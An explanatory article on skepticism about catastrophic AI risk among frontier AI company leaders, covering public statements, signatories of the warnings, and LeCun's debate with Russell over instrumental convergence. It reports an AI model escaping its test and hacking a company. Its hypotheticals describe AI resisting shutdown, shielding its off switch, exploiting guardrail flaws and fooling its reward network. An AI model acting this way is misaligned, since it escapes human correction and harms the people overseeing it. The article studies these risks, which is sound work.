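# Skepticism about catastrophic AI risk among the leaders of frontier AI companies

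## What leaders deny when they reject catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause very many deaths or the breakdown of a society. Researchers discussed it for decades before today's AI companies existed, and the heads of those companies have argued about it in public since 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) paraphrases Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as calling the extinction warning nonsense.

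Journalists tend to sort everyone else into one of these two camps, which loses a lot of information. They call a leader of a frontier developer (a company that trains general-purpose AI at or near the highest level of capability) a skeptic for objecting to talk of "doom", even if that leader expects mass-casualty cyberattacks. They use the same word for a leader who expects disaster but opposes every proposed law.

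### The terms and the case for worry

Catastrophic risk covers harm on the scale described above, whether or not humanity survives it. Existential risk is narrower and covers only outcomes in which humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to shape its own future. An engineered epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential. A stranger possibility is an existential outcome without a catastrophe, in which people live on in fair comfort but never again have a say in what happens to them.

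The two main routes to either outcome are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by a person using AI as a tool, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more strictly, adding that there must be no clear path to regaining control. Even this stricter kind of loss of control need not mean extinction. The paper *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity, all lasting indefinitely.

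The standard case for worry is that people could lose control of AI. AI systems keep getting more capable and may reach superintelligence, meaning that they far exceed human ability in nearly every field. This could happen abruptly if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, a cycle that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Developers train a model and infer its goals from its behavior, rather than writing the goals in directly. Making a model's goals and conduct match what people intend is called alignment (whose intentions count is disputed). Tests are a weak check on alignment because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. If a system with the wrong goals were also better than people at planning and hacking, it could resist correction, and nobody would get a second try. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the maker of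 ChatGPT, wrote in September 2026 that he expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

Every step there is open to dispute, and the conclusion concerns systems more capable than today's. So it matters which step a skeptic rejects.

### Four kinds of skepticism

Four positions commonly go by the one name:

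- *Denial*: extinction or takeover by AI cannot or will not happen.
- *Deferral*: it might happen one day, but it is too early to worry.
- *Redescription*: the risks are real, but "doom" is the wrong description of them.
- *Remedy skepticism*: the danger is real, but slowing down or restricting access is the wrong response.

Short public statements illustrate each of them, though the clearest ones do not always come from company heads.

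In September 2026, President Donald Trump denied the risk without giving any probability or condition: "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax," as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, makes a much more careful claim in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He thinks any estimate is a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust," which makes the risk lower than that of nuclear war but not zero. Leaders can also deny that AI will cause extinction and still worry about its misuse. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, according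 to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but favors deferring them because "there are more urgent issues and AI harms that should first be addressed." The premise that extreme risks are low at present is fairly uncontroversial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, also considers present risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He differs from those who favor deferral on lead time. Waiting is safe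 only if the danger gives a clear warning and leaves enough time afterwards to solve alignment. The Brookings commentary relied partly on signs that AI progress had slowed, but by September 2026 Axios was describing a year of enormous gains in autonomy, hacking ability and the capacity to speed up AI research.

Some statements sound like denials of catastrophic risk, but the arguments behind them support only the claim that it is further off. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong," as Fortune (2025) reported. ("Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.) His evidence was that the predicted spiral into uncontrollable superintelligence had not happened. That counts against forecasts of a takeover by mid-2025, but it is little evidence about whether one will happen by 2030.

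Redescription is the hardest of the four to interpret. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defense conference in September 2026 that "It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop." He added that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could mitigate the potential harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning Michael was rejecting, also said that "The word doom is kind of silly" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but then pointed out that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting the potential for human extinction. Both object to the word, but only Michael is playing down the danger, so it is useful to ask leaders who reject the word what outcome they would describe instead.

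Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the break-ins AI models carried out during tests in 2026 "have generally been security incidents," and that better security practice is the attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. This is the most defensible form of redescription, because it makes a claim about incidents that have happened and leaves open how to describe later ones.

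Trump also expressed remedy skepticism in July 2026, less than seven weeks before he called the danger a hoax. Asked about controls after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, he said the administration was looking at controls, but "We don't want to restrict them" to the point of coming second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

### Believing in the danger and opposing the remedy

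Denial is a claim about how likely catastrophe is, while remedy skepticism is a claim about how much a given restriction would change that likelihood. A leader can hold either view without the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the company keeps building and 25% if it stops and a less careful rival takes the lead. This executive accepts that the risk is serious but still has a reason to keep building. Outsiders can fairly ask whether the 25% is an honest estimate, since nobody can check it and it justifies what the company wanted to do anyway.

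Something close to this reasoning is common inside the leading labs. Coxon complained that researchers there see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Amodei responded to the resignation by saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and planning to keep building, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That same week, Amodei also called for AI companies to slow down. So Amodei rejects stopping alone, which would have different effects from an industry-wide slowdown. The distinction between remedies also matters in disputes over open weights, the release of a model's internal numbers so that anyone can run and modify it and nobody can recall it. A leader may oppose limits on open weights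 and welcome safety testing, or the other way round.

Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will usually see no point in restrictions meant to prevent it, and so will tend to oppose them. But opposition to a pause, or to a particular bill, is weak evidence that a leader thinks AI is safe.

### Numbers, remarks and policies as evidence of belief

Leaders reveal what they think in at least three ways, and each goes wrong differently.

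Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which researchers call p(doom), are less exact than they look. LeCun refuses to take any such number seriously, while Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts his at 99.99%. The published figures are hard to compare because they concern different events. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's is for things going very badly, which could include outcomes that most people survive, and has no date attached. Other people count the collapse of civilization, or humanity's loss of control over society. There are also no past cases to calibrate the estimates against. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess." Axios noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A p(doom) is therefore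 poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, though it is a decent sign that the speaker takes the possibility seriously.

Leaders' public remarks may overstate or understate their concern about AI risk. Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that some skeptics suspect AI companies of talking up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon, however, wrote in a post that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that chief executives may exaggerate at times to promote a product, but that the concern is much older than their companies and they are scared of what they are building. These accounts can all be true of different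 people, or of one person at different times. Reassuring remarks require the same caution as alarming ones, because a leader whose sales would suffer under new restrictions has a reason to sound calm.

Company policy is harder to fake because it costs money, but investors, rivals and the law also shape it, so it is an unclear guide to what a leader believes. A company that keeps training larger models may have a leader who sees no danger, or one who sees it and reasons like the executive with the 20% and 25%, and it would act much the same in both cases. Policy is better evidence of leaders' beliefs when it moves against the company's interest, as when Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their evaluations in the summer of 2026 to add monitoring. Anthropic's policy moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral safety commitment.

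Personal sacrifice is informative for the same reason. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, giving up a stake that could have made the warning look like promotion, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. The sacrifice makes his sincerity more credible but doesn't affect whether he is right.

### The dispute of September 2026

Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts passed 150 million views within days. Earlier events had made readers more receptive. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked the AI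 company Hugging Face, and around 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter urging the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Coxon's argument was narrower than it appeared in the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of the race, not fake, and said private companies should not be making this decision alone. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared what continued racing would force it to do. He also thought the labs' fear of one another, and of China, was sometimes excessive.

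The resignation became a political event because people still at the company agreed. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that week, saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, a notable shift for someone who had long expected gradual progress. This is strong evidence about what researchers at these companies believe, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because they share workplaces, information and habits of thought. Earlier alarms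 have also been wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

The rebuttals came from people with their own stakes in the dispute. Michael, who dismissed Coxon's message as a collection of fears in "one well-written tweet," had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use, and the two sides were in court at the time. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Yet Sacks also demanded that Anthropic's planned stock market listing wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims, which seems inconsistent with treating them as pure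 fabrication.

On September 12 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk followed. Trump replied on September 14 with six posts on his Truth Social network. According to AFP's account in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster," called the fear of AI wilder than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX," and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speaker, Trump told the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over."

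None of this disputes any particular step in the case for worry. The comparisons are to political quarrels, and the one substantive argument, that a slowdown would hand China the lead, is about remedies. If a takeover could never happen, it would need no guardrail, including a presidential one. Trump did raise one good question, which was why the AI companies would ask for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." That question is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are marketing. A week later, on September 21, he again assured the public that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Company leaders who spoke about AI risk that autumn did so with the president on record as saying there was none.

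## Which leaders signed the warnings on AI and which declined

Between March 2023 and November 2026, campaigners and governments published five prominent statements on the dangers of advanced AI, and the heads of several AI companies signed at least one of them. Signing meant agreeing to very different things from one statement to the next, so signatures may not be better evidence of belief than interviews, even though everyone who signs a given statement endorses the same words. A leader who signed in May 2023 had only to agree that preventing extinction should be a priority, while signing in October 2025 would have meant endorsing a ban on what the leader's own company was trying to build.

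### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The earliest of the five was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. It is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Signers called on every lab to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also affirmed that AI with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity," a much weaker claim than that it might kill everyone. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

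The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, among the letter's business signers. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. The letter could also attract people who doubt the extinction argument, such as Gary Marcus, who signed but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

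Sam Altman did not sign the pause letter. According to Fortune (2023), he complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause," which is an objection to the design of the remedy and does not dispute the danger. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also publicly refused to sign, but said he disagreed with the premise (he argues that intelligence brings no drive to dominate). Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott did not sign either, and their reasons are unknown.

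OpenAI had the strongest model and would have had to stop during the proposed six-month pause, while any company still below GPT-4's level could have used the time to catch up. Musk launched a rival lab, xAI, less than four months after signing. He had been warning about AI for years, so this doesn't show that his worry was insincere. But he gave up little by signing, and Altman had a commercial reason to refuse as well as the stated one.

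Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which nearly all of these people could sign. The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show publicly how many experts shared it. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't describe how it would happen, and proposes no action. Fortune remarked at the time that it "gets rid of that contentious pause business altogether."

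The chief executives of three leading labs, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all signed, publicly agreeing that extinction was a risk worth a global effort. Many of their senior colleagues also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. At Microsoft, Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz signed, but the chief executive did not. Mustafa Suleyman signed as head of the startup Inflection AI and moved to Microsoft the following year. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

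The gaps were conspicuous too. Nobody from Meta signed, and Fortune noted that the organizers' press release made a point of this. CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Musk was also missing, although two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, appear on the center's list. (Since xAI had not launched in May 2023, they either signed later or had their job titles updated.)

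### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced another, far more demanding statement. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the introduction listed dangers ranging from economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties to loss of human control and extinction.

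AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on launch day, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported more than 50,000.

Even the signers disagreed about what the statement called for. According to The Daily Beast, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban." The wording favors the second reading, because development would be illegal by default and even a company that satisfied every scientist would still need public support.

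There is no sign that Altman, Hassabis or Dario Amodei, who all signed the May 2023 warning, also signed this one, and news coverage would have led with any of their names. They may not have declined, since it is unclear whether anyone asked them. Their reasons are unknown, but their remarks in the intervening years give some idea of what had changed.

Altman's position on government control had changed the most. Two weeks before signing the extinction statement, he told US senators that the government should license the developers of the most capable models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous," and a month later he described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. Amodei was no less worried about the danger than before. Only a month before the October statement, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly"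 at 25%. Hassabis was predicting AI with the full range of human abilities within five to ten years and leading one of the labs trying to build it.

Three chief executives signed the 2023 statement and none signed the 2025 one, probably more because the text changed than because they changed their minds about extinction. They could sign the 2023 sentence and continue their work, but signing in 2025 would have meant telling employees and investors that governments should outlaw the company's main project. Amodei's later conduct supports this reading. In June 2026, Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development," according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. That is fairly close to what the pause letter had demanded three years earlier, though the letter's signers wanted labs to pause at once and Anthropic wanted the option to do so.

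### Two statements in November 2026

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted talks that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which both governments and companies signed. The text is diplomatic in tone and does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence." The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing the most advanced models. The framework would cover misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control." Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down the models they operate, even during training, and to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk."

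OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face were among the signers of Macron's Paris Call, but Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Stanciuc also noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained it was too weak.

The official lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Ottawa described its list as open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not the omission. Both governments present the company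 signatures as those of chief executives, but Microsoft's participant in the talks was its president, Brad Smith, so it is less clear whose view its signature represents.

Nine days later, and one day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers note that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could "concentrate power and escape human control," and accuse the company of racing to build it first. They also accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and staff while weakening its pledges. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the center also accuses Anthropic of pitching self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

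About 90 people signed the statement at launch, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the total passed 1,000 within a week. None of the launch signers listed a current post at a major AI lab. The closest was Babuschkin, who had left xAI to run another company. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Signing would have been awkward for the head of a competing lab, because the introduction on the statement's website accuses "Anthropic and its rivals" of being in the same race.

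### Signers by company

In the table, "no one" means that press reports or official lists show no signer from the company. A dash means only that no senior leader is known to have signed, which is weaker evidence, particularly for lists with thousands of names.

| Company | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 |
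|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CEO refused | CEO and senior staff | – | CEO | – |
| Google DeepMind | Three researchers, not the CEO | CEO and senior staff | – | No one | – |
| Anthropic | – | CEO and president | – | CEO | – |
| Microsoft | – | Two senior executives, not the CEO | – | CEO, per official lists | – |
| Meta | Chief AI scientist refused | No one | – | No one | – |
| Mistral | Not yet founded | – | – | CEO | – |
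| Nvidia | – | – | – | No one | – |
| Amazon | – | No one | – | No one | – |
| xAI | Elon Musk, before its launch | Two co-founders, not Musk | – | No one | A former co-founder |
| Cohere | – | – | – | CEO | – |
| Main Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | – | – | – | No one | – |

Apart from Altman's and LeCun's objections, the reasons for the missing signatures are unknown. Jensen Huang's general opinion of extinction warnings is well known, but the Nvidia chief may never have seen a request to sign. Several Chinese academics signed in May 2023, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the Chinese row does not mean that nobody in China was worried.

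### What a signature shows

Amodei signed the 2023 statement and kept building larger models, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if safety required it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety." The statement didn't rule this out, though. It called for a *global* priority, and someone who fully agrees with it may also believe that one company stopping alone would achieve nothing. The signature is decent evidence that Amodei takes extinction seriously, especially alongside the 25% estimate, but it was almost no help in predicting what Anthropic would do under competitive pressure.

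A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Musk signed the March 2023 letter but not the extinction statement that May, which asked for less, so his absence from the second is hard to read as disbelief. Employers can also influence who signs. According to Fortune, Hinton held back from criticizing any company while he worked for Google, and he signed the extinction statement only after leaving. Some people refuse to sign because of who else has signed. No AI executive has publicly given that reason, but the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement range from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, and almost anyone could object to someone on that list.

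The absence of a whole company is more telling than the absence of one person. To use invented numbers, if fifty senior researchers at Meta had each had an independent 10% chance of signing the extinction statement, the chance of getting no signatures would have been about 0.5%. No one at Meta had signed at launch, while OpenAI and DeepMind each supplied several senior names. Either very few people at Meta agreed with the statement, or they were not deciding independently, perhaps because LeCun's views influenced them or because managers discouraged signing. The public record does not show which.

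Whether a company signed the Paris Call is weak evidence of what its leaders believe about catastrophic risk. Mistral's chief executive has now signed the text, which counts loss of control among the risks developers should test for. But a person who thinks that risk is tiny could still agree to test for it, particularly when outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate." Google did not sign, even though the head of its AI lab had signed the much starker sentence about extinction. Google's leaders are probably more worried than Mistral's, the opposite of what the list of signatories suggests.

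People who sign the same statement may have little in common. Signers of the statement on Anthropic included Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement under the name Beff Jezos, and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models. Constantin quoted Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good.

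The wording presents the warning about AI escaping human control as Anthropic's belief, so a signer can think the warning is nonsense and still call the company hypocritical or power-hungry. Verdon's signature therefore doesn't show that accelerationists have come to fear self-improving AI. Babuschkin's is more informative because he also signed the extinction statement. He has endorsed both the claim that the danger deserves a global effort and the charge that Anthropic is handling it recklessly.

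## The argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

Yann LeCun refused to sign the pause letter in 2023 because he rejected its premise, and he has probably explained why at greater length than any other skeptic from the top of a frontier developer. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both came to think that he is wrong about this. He made the case in an essay, a research paper, lectures and a long argument on Facebook, mostly while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

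1. The wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence.
2. Machines have only the goals that people build into them.
3. People can build limits on conduct into a machine as further objectives.
4. Today's language models are far from human-level understanding.
5. So an AI takeover is not a serious prospect.

LeCun applies the first three premises to machines of any intelligence. The fourth applies only until machines surpass human intelligence, which he expects to happen eventually. *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his slides for a Harvard lecture, puts human-level AI "years to decades" away and treats later superhuman AI as certain and welcome.

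### Where the wish to dominate comes from

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the first premise in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece in *Scientific American*. They write that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination any more than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, a definition that doesn't specify the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goals, starting with survival. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

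Their evidence comes from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from 2023, LeCun added that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent, and that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. (The 2019 essay is more careful on this point and mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females.)

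This premise is plausible. A handful of species can't establish a law about all minds, but they do count against the idea that intelligence always brings a desire for power. The claim that AI escapes selection is weaker. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and advanced AI, examines this contrast between evolved minds and minds that people make. Developers do select, in a sense, because they repeatedly adjust a model toward whatever scores well and discard versions that score badly. This rewards persistence at tasks, which differs from a wish to rule but could lead to some of the same conduct. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who want to stay alive. LeCun himself complains in the Harvard slides that these models "mimic behaviors from the training set."

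### The coffee robot

A machine with no wish to dominate could still do dangerous things if they helped it achieve another goal. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the thesis that most goals give a capable agent reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection when LeCun posted the 2019 essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

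Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent picks actions, moves between states and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. A nearby human will switch the robot off with probability *p*, unless the robot first presses a button that switches off the human. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button first. Pressing is therefore the best plan whenever *p* is above zero, even though the designer never put in hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

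LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, and asked why anyone would build one. He is right within the toy model. If pressing the button carries a penalty *k*, pressing it yields 1 − *k*, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever *k* is larger than *p*.

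LeCun's other replies varied in strength. He pointed out that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no reason to protect itself. That is true of errands but not of open-ended work such as running a company. He wanted designers to be able to add terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaves, which helps unless the machine acts to prevent the change, as its current objective may give it reason to do. He also argued that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, and that a specialized machine built to neutralize a rogue one "will win every time" if the two have similar computing resources. His only support for this was the general claim that specialized machines beat general ones. Russell found the proposal terrifying, and Bengio took Russell's worry to be that the defending machines could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that they would be like police, with jurisdiction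 only over AI systems.

Zador, who sided with LeCun and argued that safeguards are easy, then made a suggestion that helped Russell's case. He thought killing people was an unnatural solution, since an omnipotent robot could just as well put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. A penalty for harming humans would not discourage the robot from using a forcefield, so the designer has to anticipate that case too.

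The two sides also drew different lessons from Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun considered it unremarkable that the company had corrected bad side effects after they emerged. Both descriptions fit, but Russell is worried about systems that could resist such a correction, which Facebook's software could not do.

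LeCun eventually said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought they disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a powerful system with a bad objective that they can't change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so somebody could share LeCun's optimism and still want a lot of safety work.

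In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the thread realized they should be debating how likely power-seeking is, given their beliefs about what objectives agents will have. That seems right. Russell's example shows that dangerous conduct doesn't require a drive to dominate, so the second premise can't rule out such conduct even if people choose every goal. But the example doesn't show how often carefully designed objectives would lead to it.

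### How an objective-driven system would choose

LeCun has a specific design in mind for his safeguards. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine that imagines the results of its actions and scores them before it acts. Each round goes as follows:

1. A perception module turns sensor data into a description of the current state of the world, s[0].
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
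3. A world model predicts the states that would follow, working out each s[t+1] from s[t] and a[t].
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, C(s[t]), and adds up the numbers. Lower is better.
5. The actor revises the actions to bring the total down, repeating the prediction and scoring until it has a cheap plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or first few actions, stores the states and costs in memory, and starts again.

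The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which LeCun compares to pain and hunger. Designers hard-wire it, and neither learning nor outside modification may change it. TC is a trainable critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the machine doesn't have to simulate everything. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms. For the intrinsic cost:

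IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things this part could measure. In the 2024 slides, LeCun calls such safety terms guardrail objectives and applies them to the whole predicted future. The machine then looks for the actions that minimize, roughly:

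task cost of s[T] + guardrail costs of s[1], s[2], …, s[T]

In an example with invented numbers, a robot can reach the kitchen in two ways. Pushing past a child has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 100, while walking around the child has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost. The robot compares the totals, 101 and 3, and walks around the child. An attraction of this design is that the robot accounts for the harm before it moves. LeCun says that guardrails of this kind can make AI systems "safe by construction."

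### Whether the guardrails would hold

The robot avoids only harm that its guardrail detects. If the guardrail recognizes people by their height, it may not classify a crouching child as a person, and the robot will push past. Planning makes such mistakes more dangerous because the robot searches a huge number of plans for the one that scores best, and a plan scores better than it should when the guardrail misses its harm. So the search will tend to find flaws in the guardrail that would rarely come up by chance.

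Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops this objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper doesn't specify the intrinsic cost in any detail, so Byrnes had to guess at one. In his version, people label video frames by how much human joy, company, praise and pain they show, and designers put a network trained on those labels into the intrinsic cost. A machine could score extremely well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin while they thanked it. It could also make films that fool the network into giving high scores, which would give it a reason to stop people from turning the films off.

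Byrnes adds that some of the drives LeCun lists, such as hunger and curiosity, would give the machine reasons to seek control over its power supply and surroundings. He thinks the design's safety depends on solving a hard, unsolved problem, though he doesn't consider the design hopeless.

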